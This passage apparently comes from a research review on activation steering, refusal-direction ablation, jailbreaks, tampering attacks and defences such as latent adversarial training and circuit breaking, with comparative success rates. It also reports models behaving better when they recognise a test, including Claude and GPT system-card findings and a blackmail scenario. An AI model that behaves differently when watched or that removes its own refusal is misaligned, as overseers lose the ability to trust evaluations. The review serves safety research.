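| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 7% | 45% | 73% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 14% | 40% | 56% | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 13% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8% | 4% | 40% | 56% | at most 40% |

In every model, the combined rate is higher than it would be if steering and jailbreaks acted independently, which is good evidence that they affect something in common. A single threshold fits the first row fairly well. If the signals of different requests follow a bell curve of constant width, the shift that raises the rate from 3% to 7% would also raise it from 45% to 61%, which is more than half of the observed increase.

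A single margin can't explain the last row. Steering made Gemma slightly safer on plain requests and much less safe on jailbroken ones, whereas lowering one shared signal should have made it less safe on both. The four-point improvement could be chance, but all five methods produced it. A likely reason is that the researchers had tuned their vectors to preserve refusals of plain requests and not resistance to jailbreaks. The model's decision must then depend on more than one quantity.

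Adaptive jailbreaks give weaker evidence. If the JSON vector and the jailbreak acted independently on Llama-2, the expected success rate would be about 80%, and Xiong and colleagues observed 89%. But their jailbreak rewrites the request many times, so even an independent weakness has many chances to appear. Gu and colleagues concluded that their noise and an optimised suffix reinforce each other. Combining them beat the suffix alone by a wide margin in all six models, but it clearly beat the noise alone in only one and did worse in four.

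### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain their results geometrically. A steering vector that points partly against the refusal direction should weaken refusal, whatever behaviour it was meant to produce. For each vector, they computed its cosine with the refusal direction and the change in jailbreak success between steering strongly against the behaviour and steering strongly towards it. With one of the templates, the correlation between these two measures was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Qwen2.5 3B, the smallest, showed no clear relationship. Judging by the p-value for that model, each correlation rests on only nine or ten vectors, but finding it in five models makes a coincidence unlikely.

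They then removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction and steered with the rest. The average change in jailbreak success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models, so the removed part did not cause the whole effect. In Qwen2.5 14B with one template, for instance, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

The overlap predicts the effect well but accounts for little of it. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because refusal also involves other directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or because later layers regenerate the part they removed. The way Li and colleagues measured the correlation may also contribute. They subtracted the success rate when steering one way from the rate when steering the opposite way, which cancels any general disruption that raises both rates equally. The correlation therefore covers only the part of the effect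 that depends on the vector's sign, while the removal test covers all of it. Some of the effect that remained after removal may be general disruption.

One of the five methods in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* provides a similar test. It finds a direction for over-refusal, makes it perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusal, and ablates it. This left plain refusals almost unchanged in Llama 3.1 8B, but the safety score under jailbreaks fell by 25 points, compared with 28 for the ordinary difference of means. In the other three models, the score fell by 9 to 12 points, compared with 15 or 16. Avoiding the refusal direction seems to help somewhat, but most of the loss remains.

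The refusal direction also doesn't control refusal equally well in every experiment. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) ablated it in five models and found that refusal fell in Command-R, fell less in Mistral and Llama, and rose in Qwen and Gemma. That conflicts with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who removed refusal this way in Qwen and Gemma models. The studies used different versions of the models, and a poorly chosen direction could also produce such a result, so the conflict doesn't refute the earlier finding. But it makes a vector's low overlap with one estimated refusal direction weak evidence that the vector doesn't affect refusal.

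### How much refusal a random vector can remove

Random vectors are a useful test of the overlap explanation because we can calculate their typical overlap in advance. In d dimensions, the squares of a unit vector's cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to one. For a random direction, all the squares have the same average, so that average is 1/d. The cosine with any fixed direction therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

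Even a random vector as long as the activation therefore typically changes the refusal signal by only 1.6% of the activation's length, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Epifantsev and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.34 between clearly harmful prompts and the refusal direction in this model, about 20 standard deviations above benign prompts. The gap between the open-ended and multiple-choice forms of their hazardous questions was smaller, at about 4.5 standard deviations. A random vector would cover even that gap only about four times in a million, whereas Korznikov and colleagues observed compliance in 4.6% of cases, or 46,000 in a million.

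Even if refusal depends on several directions, a random vector still overlaps with them very little. The part of a random unit vector that lies within k dimensions has a typical length of √(k/4096), which is 0.035 for the five-dimensional cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. To capture half of a random vector's length, refusal would have to depend on about 1,000 dimensions, and overlap with refusal would then differ little from general fragility.

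The seven most damaging features don't overlap with the refusal direction either. Korznikov and colleagues report cosines between −0.022 and 0.024, about what random directions would give. They conclude that steering interferes with the process that produces refusal instead of suppressing a finished refusal signal. This is plausible, but a cosine at the layer where they add the vector can't establish it, because later layers could turn a vector that barely overlaps with the refusal direction into a drop in the refusal signal. A more direct test would add a random vector that makes the model comply, then reset the refusal signal in later layers to its normal value, as Yu and colleagues did for jailbreaks. If refusal returned, random steering and jailbreaks would both end by lowering the refusal signal, even though they start differently.

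Dilution could also explain some of the damage. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it. If the stream has length 1 and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the total has length √2, and rescaling reduces every existing signal to 71% of its strength. A refusal cosine of 0.34 would become 0.24. By Epifantsev and colleagues' figures, this alone shouldn't make the model accept a clearly harmful request, but it could change its response to borderline ones. Dilution would also explain why random steering weakens refusal more often than it strengthens it. Overlap can't explain this imbalance, because random overlaps are positive as often as negative.

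### Controls and checks for broken output

The main experiments of Li and colleagues, of Xiong and colleagues and of the over-refusal study don't use a random vector of the same length as a control, though it would be the natural one. Some of their results are still too large or too specific for general damage to fully explain. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors had an average effect of only 4 or 5 points on plain requests, far below the 36.5 points that the compliance vector added in Llama-3. General damage also can't easily explain why some vectors make jailbreaks less successful. But smaller effects, such as the 11.5 points from the JSON vector or a change of under 15 points from one of Li and colleagues' vectors, would be more convincing if compared with the effect of a random vector of equal length in the same model.

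Random controls are harder to interpret when researchers ablate a direction than when they add one. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) studied requests written in unusual scripts, including Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters. For Arabizi requests that a model had understood and refused, ablating its Arabic refusal direction removed refusals, while ablating a random direction removed none. This is good evidence that the refusal direction is special, but not that refusal can withstand random disturbances. An activation contains very little of any random direction, so ablating one in a 4,096-dimensional model typically changes the activation by 1.6% of its length, far less than the random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues added.

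Steering can also make a model's replies incoherent, and a judge might mistake nonsense for compliance. Korznikov and colleagues told their judge to count incoherent or repetitive replies as safe. In one model, stronger steering eventually lowered the measured harm because the replies stopped making sense. When they had people check 100 replies that the judge had marked as harmful, the people disagreed with 6 of the verdicts. Li and colleagues put incomprehensible replies in a separate category, and Xiong and colleagues used a classifier that counts a reply only if it is both harmful and relevant. Nonsense is therefore unlikely to account for much of the reported harm. If anything, these strict rules hide cases in which the model tried to comply but could no longer write properly.

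It is harder to judge whether steering leaves a model's other abilities intact. Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering, at the strength used in their main test, lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than one point. But in *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models to try to switch off hidden backdoors, and found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. The over-refusal study gives stronger evidence because it also tested written solutions to maths problems and the fluency of ordinary replies. Most of its methods caused no significant loss on either, but made the models much easier to jailbreak. This suggests that resistance to jailbreaks is more fragile than general ability, at least under vectors that target refusal.

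### Refusal and prompt injection

If refusal were one part of a general safety mechanism, removing it should weaken other protections too. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) tested this in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The experiments suppressed the refusal direction in four families of open models. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, refusal rates fell from 29–85% to 0–3%. The agents could still carry out the tasks, and one completed 73% of them.

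The researchers also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Three of the four families resisted these attacks about as well as before. This result is the clearest evidence against the idea that safety is a single quantity that any intervention uses up. It also counts against the idea that general fragility caused the loss of refusal in this experiment, since indiscriminate damage would probably have weakened both protections. The fourth family was an exception, so refusal and resistance to injection aren't separate in every model.

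There are good reasons for the two protections to differ. Refusing a harmful request requires a model to recognise dangerous content, whereas resisting a prompt injection requires it to recognise that an instruction comes from someone who isn't entitled to give it, even though the instruction may be harmless. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that injections succeed because models judge who is speaking by writing style rather than by the markers that separate a user's message from a tool's output. Removing the refusal direction would have no obvious effect on that judgement.

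Other work suggests that obedience to injected instructions has its own direction. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compared runs that differed only in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. In each of five open models, it found a direction that reduces this obedience when subtracted. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* also found an internal signal for whether a model is carrying out the original task or the injected one, and derived a single steering vector that favours the original. Measuring the cosine between such a direction and the refusal direction in the same model would help explain the separation. So would the reverse experiment, making a model more obedient to injected text and checking whether it still refuses harmful requests.

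Refusal can weaken when a model works as an agent, even if no one intervenes on its activations. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that access to tools lowered the refusal signal on harmful requests in four of five models. A low signal also predicted unsafe tool calls, with scores of 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The paper calls the refusal direction a partial mediator because it predicts unsafe actions without fully controlling them.

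### Models that resist steering

Decoy Direction Optimization, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, edits a model's weights after training to make refusal harder to remove by altering the model's internals. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) reports that the method reduced the success of standard refusal ablation in Llama 3 from 85% to 1.8% and kept the rate below 10% across six model families. An automated attack that searches for changes to the weights still succeeded 18% of the time, down from 88.7%.

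A low attack success rate after one ablation may mean only that the attacker removed the wrong direction. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) therefore uses a more demanding test for models trained to spread refusal over more directions. After removing one direction, it computes a new one from the altered model, removes that too, and repeats. It also optimises a set of directions to remove together, which doesn't depend on the difference of means giving the right direction.

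These defences would also help test whether steering and jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. A decoy that misleads the search for the refusal direction has no obvious way to protect the model against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can work without anyone locating that direction. Spreading refusal over more directions might protect against both steering and jailbreaks, if a prompt then has to suppress more of them at once. Running the same jailbreaks on a model before and after adding each defence would show whether a defence against steering also protects against jailbreaks.

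## Comparisons across models: does weakness to tampering predict weakness to prompts?

Testing a single model before and after a defence gives only one comparison. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared 65 models under attacks on their inputs and on their internals. Models that were weak to one kind of attack tended to be weak to the other. This supports the least demanding version of the single-weakness claim, that both kinds of attack succeed against the same models. But the 65 models are closely related, and the internal attacks that gave the clearest results changed the models' weights rather than their activations.

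### Models trained to forget

All 65 models began as Llama-3 8B Instruct. Che and colleagues trained it to forget hazardous biology while keeping its other abilities. They used eight training methods, saved eight snapshots from each, and added one model that another team had released. They measured the remaining hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. They measured an attack's success by how many percentage points it added to a model's score.

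Five attacks changed only the input. Three were automated searches for effective strings of text, one had another language model write and revise the text, and one was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The other six attacks tampered with the model, but only two of them were activation interventions. One perturbed the activations in a hidden layer, and the other perturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens as they enter the first layer. Of the remaining four, one removed the weights that seemed to matter least, and three briefly retrained the model, one on ordinary encyclopaedia text and two on biology papers.

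Each attack had to use the same text or the same change to the model for every question. An attack fitted to a single question could force the right letter without recovering any knowledge, much as Fort forced models to output random tokens. These are the scores for the original model and for the best snapshot from four of the methods:

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
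|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3 8B Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Rerouting (moves activations on hazardous topics to unrelated directions) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Misdirection (disturbs activations on hazardous text) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper resistance (trains against later retraining) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Unlearning had suppressed the knowledge in most of the models without removing it. Brief retraining recovered more than 30 points for every method that left the model usable. The tamper-resistant model withstood retraining, but it could barely write fluently. Input attacks were much less effective. For five of the eight methods, the best input attack added only 1 or 2 points, compared with 5 points for the original Llama, which had not undergone unlearning.

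### What the attacks have in common

The results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each of the 11 attacks. Principal component analysis summarises the grid with a few scores for each model, chosen so that their weighted sums reproduce the columns as closely as possible. Three of these scores, called components, accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

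The 89% is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the researchers did not put the columns on a common scale. If the gains from retraining vary between models by 15 points and those from prompts by 3, retraining contributes 25 times as much variance. Three components could then reach 89% while describing the input attacks poorly. The first component mainly separates the two biology retraining attacks from all the others. The success rates of the five input attacks also had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so their columns provide little more information than one column would.

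Comparing the columns directly is more informative. The hidden-layer attack, the embedding attack, removing weights and retraining on encyclopaedia text all tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks. This is the main evidence that models vulnerable to activation interventions also tend to be vulnerable to prompts.

Some of this correlation may only reflect how much each model had forgotten. An early snapshot has lost little knowledge, so no attack can restore much. Suppose one snapshot scores 65% and another 25%, both down from 70%. If one attack always restores a fifth of the lost score, it adds 1 point to the first snapshot and 9 to the second. If another always restores three fifths, it adds 3 and 27. The gains from the two attacks correlate perfectly, but they don't show which model hides its knowledge better. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had forgotten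 a lot and kept their other abilities, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of models suggests. Snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so the sample is probably closer to eight independent models than to 65. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation would have to reach 0.24 with 65 independent models, but 0.71 with eight. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models aren't independent and treat their p-values only as a rough guide.

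### Predicting the worst input attack

An evaluator usually wants to know how much damage the worst prompt could do, even if nobody has tried it yet. To imitate this situation, Che and colleagues used a model's results under a few attacks to predict its result under the most successful input attack. They tested each prediction on models from a training method left out of the fit. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation from r = 0.77 to 0.83.

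That improvement may be partly due to having more sets of predictors to choose from. The figures are for the best set of four attacks, and there are only 5 possible sets using the five input attacks, but 330 using all 11 attacks. The 330 include those 5, so the best of them can't be worse. But the wider choice probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because it should have given the same advantage in predicting the average success of input attacks, and tampering results did not consistently help there.

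Che and colleagues also point out that each of the five best sets of three predictors included a tampering attack. But 200 of the 220 possible sets include one, so five sets drawn at random would all include one about 62% of the time. Three of the five best sets included retraining on biology and two included the embedding attack, but none included the hidden-layer attack. If activations in the middle of the network held special information about the worst prompt, we would expect the hidden-layer attack to do better.

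The UK AI Security Institute contributed a tougher test, using an attack that only its own staff among the co-authors knew. Correlations with this attack were weaker, and only removing weights and retraining on encyclopaedia text still showed a clear relationship. Tampering results also did not strongly predict scores on the institute's separate test of hazardous biology, so they may not carry over between tasks.

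The two methods that still predicted success don't target the hidden knowledge. They disturb the model in ways unrelated to biology, yet in some models the forgotten knowledge returns. These models may therefore also be vulnerable to unfamiliar prompts because they are fragile in general. That would fit the finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random vectors can weaken refusal, and it doesn't require prompts and interventions to act through the same directions.

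### Retraining as an upper bound

The better of the two biology retraining attacks did at least as well as the best input attack in 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's attack in 60. Che and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use retraining to get a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve.

This result concerns changes to weights and doesn't transfer to activation interventions. A researcher who could set every activation freely would be at least as powerful as an attacker with prompts, because they could copy in the activations from any prompt's run. But the interventions in these experiments are far more limited. The hidden-layer attack adds a perturbation of restricted size at one layer, so a good prompt may be more effective.

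The estimate from retraining can also be too cautious to be useful. For the rerouted model in the table, the estimated worst case is 66%, but the best input attack reached only 28%. Retraining can't show whether nobody has found the right prompt yet or whether no prompt can recover the knowledge.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with jailbreaks on nine versions of Llama-3 8B Instruct, including one that its developer had trained to comply with every request. They found no reliable correlation between a model's weakness to tampering and its weakness to their five input attacks. With only nine models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so they could have missed a weaker one. Retraining was more effective than the best of the five input attacks on every model except the one that already complied.

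However, the cautious estimate failed for Cascade, a stronger, proprietary attack from Haize Labs that jailbreaks models over several turns of conversation. Tampering generally did not succeed more often than Cascade, but their success rates correlated across the nine models. Tampering may therefore help rank models by their vulnerability to a strong jailbreak while underestimating how often that jailbreak succeeds.

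### A model that resists the prompt but not the steering

Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple jailbreak that sets how the model's reply begins. They tested seven chat models on 572 harmful requests, and again counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Model | No attack | Fixed reply opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
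| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Both attacks worked on six of the models. The seventh had gone through latent adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave well while its activations are perturbed. The jailbreak never worked on it, but steering succeeded 91% of the time.

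This exception supports the view of Mishra and colleagues that success at steering doesn't imply vulnerability to prompts. It is also compatible with the correlations in the unlearned models, because a correlation is a tendency and can hold despite exceptions. Even with the exception included, the success rates of the two attacks have a correlation of 0.94 across the seven models. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the exception itself, the adversarially trained Llama, which has the lowest success rate for both attacks. Without that model, the correlation is −0.25, and even this means little because steering succeeded almost every time on the other six.

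The unlearned models contain similar exceptions. Retraining restored 40 points to the rerouted model, while no input attack restored more than 2.

The rates in the table are hard to trust because Mishra and colleagues counted successes with a phrase search. It gave Llama 3.1 8B a rate of 39.7% with no attack, whereas Korznikov and colleagues, who used different requests and a model as judge, found no compliance. Fixing the opening of a reply may also displace the stock phrase that the search looks for, whatever the model writes next. For the adversarially trained model, the main doubt is about the 91%, because the difference between the columns would shrink if many of its steered replies were incoherent.

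The 0% also covers only one simple jailbreak. Che and colleagues tested nine models, including a Llama with latent adversarial training, and jailbroke every safety-trained one in some way. Retraining and Cascade worked best. The last row therefore shows that steering can succeed where a particular prompt fails, but not whether the model resists prompts in general.

### The case for internal stress tests

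Testing a model with prompts can only show that its worst behaviour is at least as bad as the worst reply found. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible strings of 20 tokens, so no search comes close to covering them. Che and colleagues compare tampering to designing buildings for several times the load they are likely to carry. Tampering also took much less computation than their gradient-guided searches for text. If anyone can download a model's weights, tampering is itself a realistic attack.

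The comparison with buildings works less well for models that outsiders can reach only through prompts. A heavier load on a floor is more of what the floor already carries, whereas an activation intervention puts a model into states that prompts almost never reproduce exactly. A building that fails at three times its expected load probably has a reduced safety margin at the expected load too, but a model that fails under steering may still refuse every harmful prompt that its users write.

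When a model withstands strong tampering, the result is more informative about its weakness to prompts than a failure would be. If short retraining can't bring back the knowledge a model has forgotten, a prompt is unlikely to do so. Such results are rare at present. None of the seven chat models withstood steering, and none of the unlearned models that could still write well withstood retraining. Mishra and colleagues recommend that evaluators report vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to internal changes separately, which seems right as long as so many models fail the internal test.

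### Steering models that recognise a test

Since late 2025, Anthropic has also used steering in its safety tests to check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test than it would with real users. Prompts can't easily reveal this, because the model may recognise any of them as a test. Evaluators can instead steer against the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

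This use of steering is more relevant to ordinary use than removing refusal is. It is meant to create a condition that is common when a model works for a real user, in which nothing indicates a test. The steered activations may not exactly match any natural ones, but the evaluator can compare them with activations that occur naturally in that condition.

Hua (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often when it seemed to be in an evaluation. Steering made the model write code during evaluations as it would in deployment. The researchers computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector can't simply have encoded the trained habit.

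The first prominent use of such steering on a commercial model was in the pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hua recounts that Anthropic steered the model with features from a sparse autoencoder and with differences between its activations on contrasting statements, such as one calling a scenario real and another calling it fictional. The model then less often mentioned being tested, and sometimes gave more misaligned replies. According to Mishra and colleagues, its rate of unsafe replies rose from near zero in the standard tests to 8% with one of the vectors.

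Anthropic (2026) examined evaluation awareness again in Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical commentary, reports that suppressing vectors related to evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

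An increase in compliance under steering doesn't prove that awareness of the test had been holding the model back, because random vectors can also raise compliance. The increase counts as evidence about awareness only if it is larger than the effect of unrelated control vectors. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) repeated Anthropic's method on the open model GLM-5, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. According to gentic.news, the team ran many such control vectors alongside those meant to suppress awareness.

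Anthropic's later results vary. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers steering against awareness of being tested and, separately, against awareness of being graded. Steering against awareness of being graded changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. At the end of June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

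Steering can also test explanations of behaviour that don't involve awareness. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an investigation of reckless actions by the model. Vectors for calm and relaxed states made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while vectors for frustration or for a cautious, perfectionist character had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in activations just before destructive actions in unsteered runs, which connects the intervention to states the model reaches by itself.

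OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deals with evaluation awareness in another way, by looking for it in the model's written reasoning. In simulated coding work, Astra showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actions drew about 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol's. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. But this filter misses awareness that a model never mentions. The evaluator Apollo Research found stated awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples in its own tests, depending on how long the model reasoned, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence either way.

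Unspoken awareness does occur, and it doesn't always improve behaviour. For Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, researchers used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. They applied it mostly to an early snapshot, in conversations that automated monitoring had flagged. In some of these, the activations represented the situation as a fake test of whether the model would refuse, and the model complied anyway. Suppressing awareness in such a case might make the model refuse. If suppression leads the model to refuse some requests and comply with others, it can change many replies without changing the average rate of misbehaviour.

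## Training trials: hardening models against internal perturbation

Training trials, unlike comparisons between models, can show what happens when someone repairs one of the two weaknesses. Researchers perturb a model's activations while training it to refuse, then attack the finished model with prompts. In most trials, adding the perturbations makes the model considerably more resistant to these attacks than ordinary refusal training alone. This is some of the best evidence that the weaknesses overlap, since the perturbations should add nothing if the weaknesses were unrelated. But some jailbreaks work as well as before, and models that have become hard to jailbreak often still stop refusing when someone ablates their refusal direction.

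### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail, then trains the model to respond correctly to them. Finding each adversarial prompt is slow for language models because tokens are discrete. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the model's activations, which are continuous, so gradient descent can find a damaging change in a few steps.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, paired each harmful request x with a harmful reply and a refusal. Split the model into a lower part f, which computes activations from the request, and an upper part g, which computes the reply from the activations. Let L be the prediction loss for a given reply, which is low when the model finds that reply likely. Each training step begins with the weights fixed and a search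 for

δ* = the change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful reply).

The search follows the gradient and shortens δ whenever it exceeds the limit ε. The training then leaves δ* in place and updates the weights θ to minimise

L(g(f(x) + δ*), refusal).

The update changes the model, so the next step needs a new search. Researchers call this a min-max problem after an older version in which δ and θ pull the same loss in opposite directions:

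min over θ, max over δ, of L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal).

Sheshadri and colleagues found that aiming δ at a specific harmful reply worked about as well as the older version against some jailbreaks and much better against others.

In one trial, Llama-3 8B Instruct was trained with perturbations in several layers and in the token embeddings, and with a penalty for any change in its predictions on ordinary conversations. An adversarial suffix succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after plain refusal training and 0.9% after refusal training with perturbations. For an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, the corresponding rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%. Plain refusal training therefore accounted for most of the gain against suffixes, but the rewriting attack succeeded less often only when perturbations were added.

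The Llama-3 runs perturbed hidden layers and embeddings together, so the effects of the two can't be separated. In Llama-2, where the researchers also tried perturbing embeddings alone, the combination was the most robust on average. The attack success rates are probably too high, since a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks were false positives. The researchers also manually found prompts that still jailbroke the trained Llama-3.

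The same training removed backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger phrase sets off, without using the trigger. So perturbing activations during training can suppress a behaviour even when the developer doesn't know which input produces it.

### Removing the refusal direction during training

Yu and colleagues' restoration test had suggested that jailbreaks work by lowering the refusal signal. So instead of searching for δ, they removed that signal directly and trained the model to refuse without it. They call this method refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT).

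Every four training steps, the researchers computed a new refusal direction for each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They then removed these directions from the activations on a random share of the harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway. Without its usual signal, the model had to recognise harm by other cues. Recomputing the directions matters because training could otherwise shift the signal to a slightly different direction, and the ablation would no longer remove it. The finished model runs without any intervention.

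These are the attack success rates for Llama-3 8B, averaged over three automated judges, with the number of forward and backward passes through the model that each training step needs:

| Training | No attack | Suffix | Rewriting by another model | Ablation | Passes (forward / backward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
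| Training on adversarial suffixes | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,566 / 6 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| Latent adversarial training | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

The most informative comparison is between ReFAT and refusal training, because they used the same data and differed only in the ablation. Adding the ablation more than halved the success rates of both the suffix attack and the rewriting attack. The suffix attack's success rate also fell in other models, from 57.5% to 16.6% in Mistral 7B and from 54.7% to 11.6% in Gemma 7B. ReFAT's training included no jailbreak prompts, so the protection must have carried over from the internal perturbation.

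Llama trained with ReFAT gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests even without an attack, so some of its remaining failures have little to do with the attacks. The row for latent adversarial training is less comparable with the others because Yu and colleagues tested a model that Sheshadri's team had trained on different data.

Under ablation, the original Llama often opened with a friendly remark and then gave harmful instructions. After ReFAT training, the ablated model often opened in the same cheerful tone but then refused.

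### Why resistance to prompts doesn't bring resistance to ablation

Latent adversarial training cut the success rate of suffix attacks on Llama from 27.1% to 9.1%, but cut that of ablation only from 53.3% to 45.0%. In Gemma, training on perturbed embeddings lowered suffix success to 14.9%, but ablation succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 44.2% after plain refusal training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider gap for a Llama-3 8B with latent adversarial training, against which suffixes succeeded 2.0% of the time and ablation 91.0%. The hardened Llama that Mishra and colleagues tested fits the same pattern, since it resisted a fixed reply opening but not steering.

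The limit ε may explain this. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds 5, a harmful request produces a signal of 8, and a jailbreak lowers it by 4. A model trained against perturbations of up to 4 can learn to produce a signal of 10. The jailbreak then leaves 6, and the model refuses. But ablation sets the signal to 0 whether it started at 8 or at 10. ReFAT trains the model with the signal removed, so a stronger signal doesn't help and the model has to develop another way to refuse.

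Adversarial training is associated with less superposition in image models, and latent adversarial training also seems to alter a model's geometry. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2 7B. They measured how much of the variation in activation differences between harmful and harmless requests lay along the two main directions. The share was 74% after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original chat model and 49% after training on perturbed embeddings. Latent adversarial training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, as one would expect if it had strengthened the model's existing signal.

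Abbas and colleagues then ablated each model's own refusal direction. The model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. They conclude that latent training made the model more vulnerable to this attack. With 520 requests, though, the gap between 16.9% and 20.4% could easily be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that latent training didn't help. In all three models, ablating the refusal direction from the latent-trained model reduced refusals the most.

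Changing the training text can make a model resist ablation without any perturbation during training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the weakness of a small OLMo model to training refusals that nearly all begin the same way, which concentrates what the model learns in a few directions. Varying the openings made refusal harder to ablate. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models on longer refusals that include a neutral overview of the topic and a short ethical reason. Three models trained this way still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests after ablation. Jailbreaking such models would be a good test of whether resistance to ablation carries over to adversarial prompts, because their training involves neither adversarial prompts nor altered activations.

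### Representation rerouting

Zou and colleagues introduced representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as training a model until its activations on harmful content are perpendicular to those of the original model. Training does this by pushing the cosine between the new and original activations towards zero.

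Rerouting doesn't search for a damaging perturbation or require the model to learn to refuse. Latent adversarial training and ReFAT are meant to keep the model refusing under attack, while rerouting is meant to work after refusal has failed. A jailbreak may still get the model to start a harmful reply, but the model no longer has the activations it would need to continue, and the output often turns into nonsense.

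In Llama-3 8B, Xie and colleagues found that rerouting reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 24% to 0%. Ablating the refusal direction also seemed to fail when they computed the direction from the rerouted model, with a success rate of 1.2%. But when they ablated the original model's direction in the rerouted model, the attack succeeded 48.0% of the time, so the low figure had come largely from ablating the wrong direction. In Llama-2 7B, the rerouted model's own direction worked better, with a success rate of 66.0% compared with 7.9% for the original's. An evaluator therefore has to try both directions.

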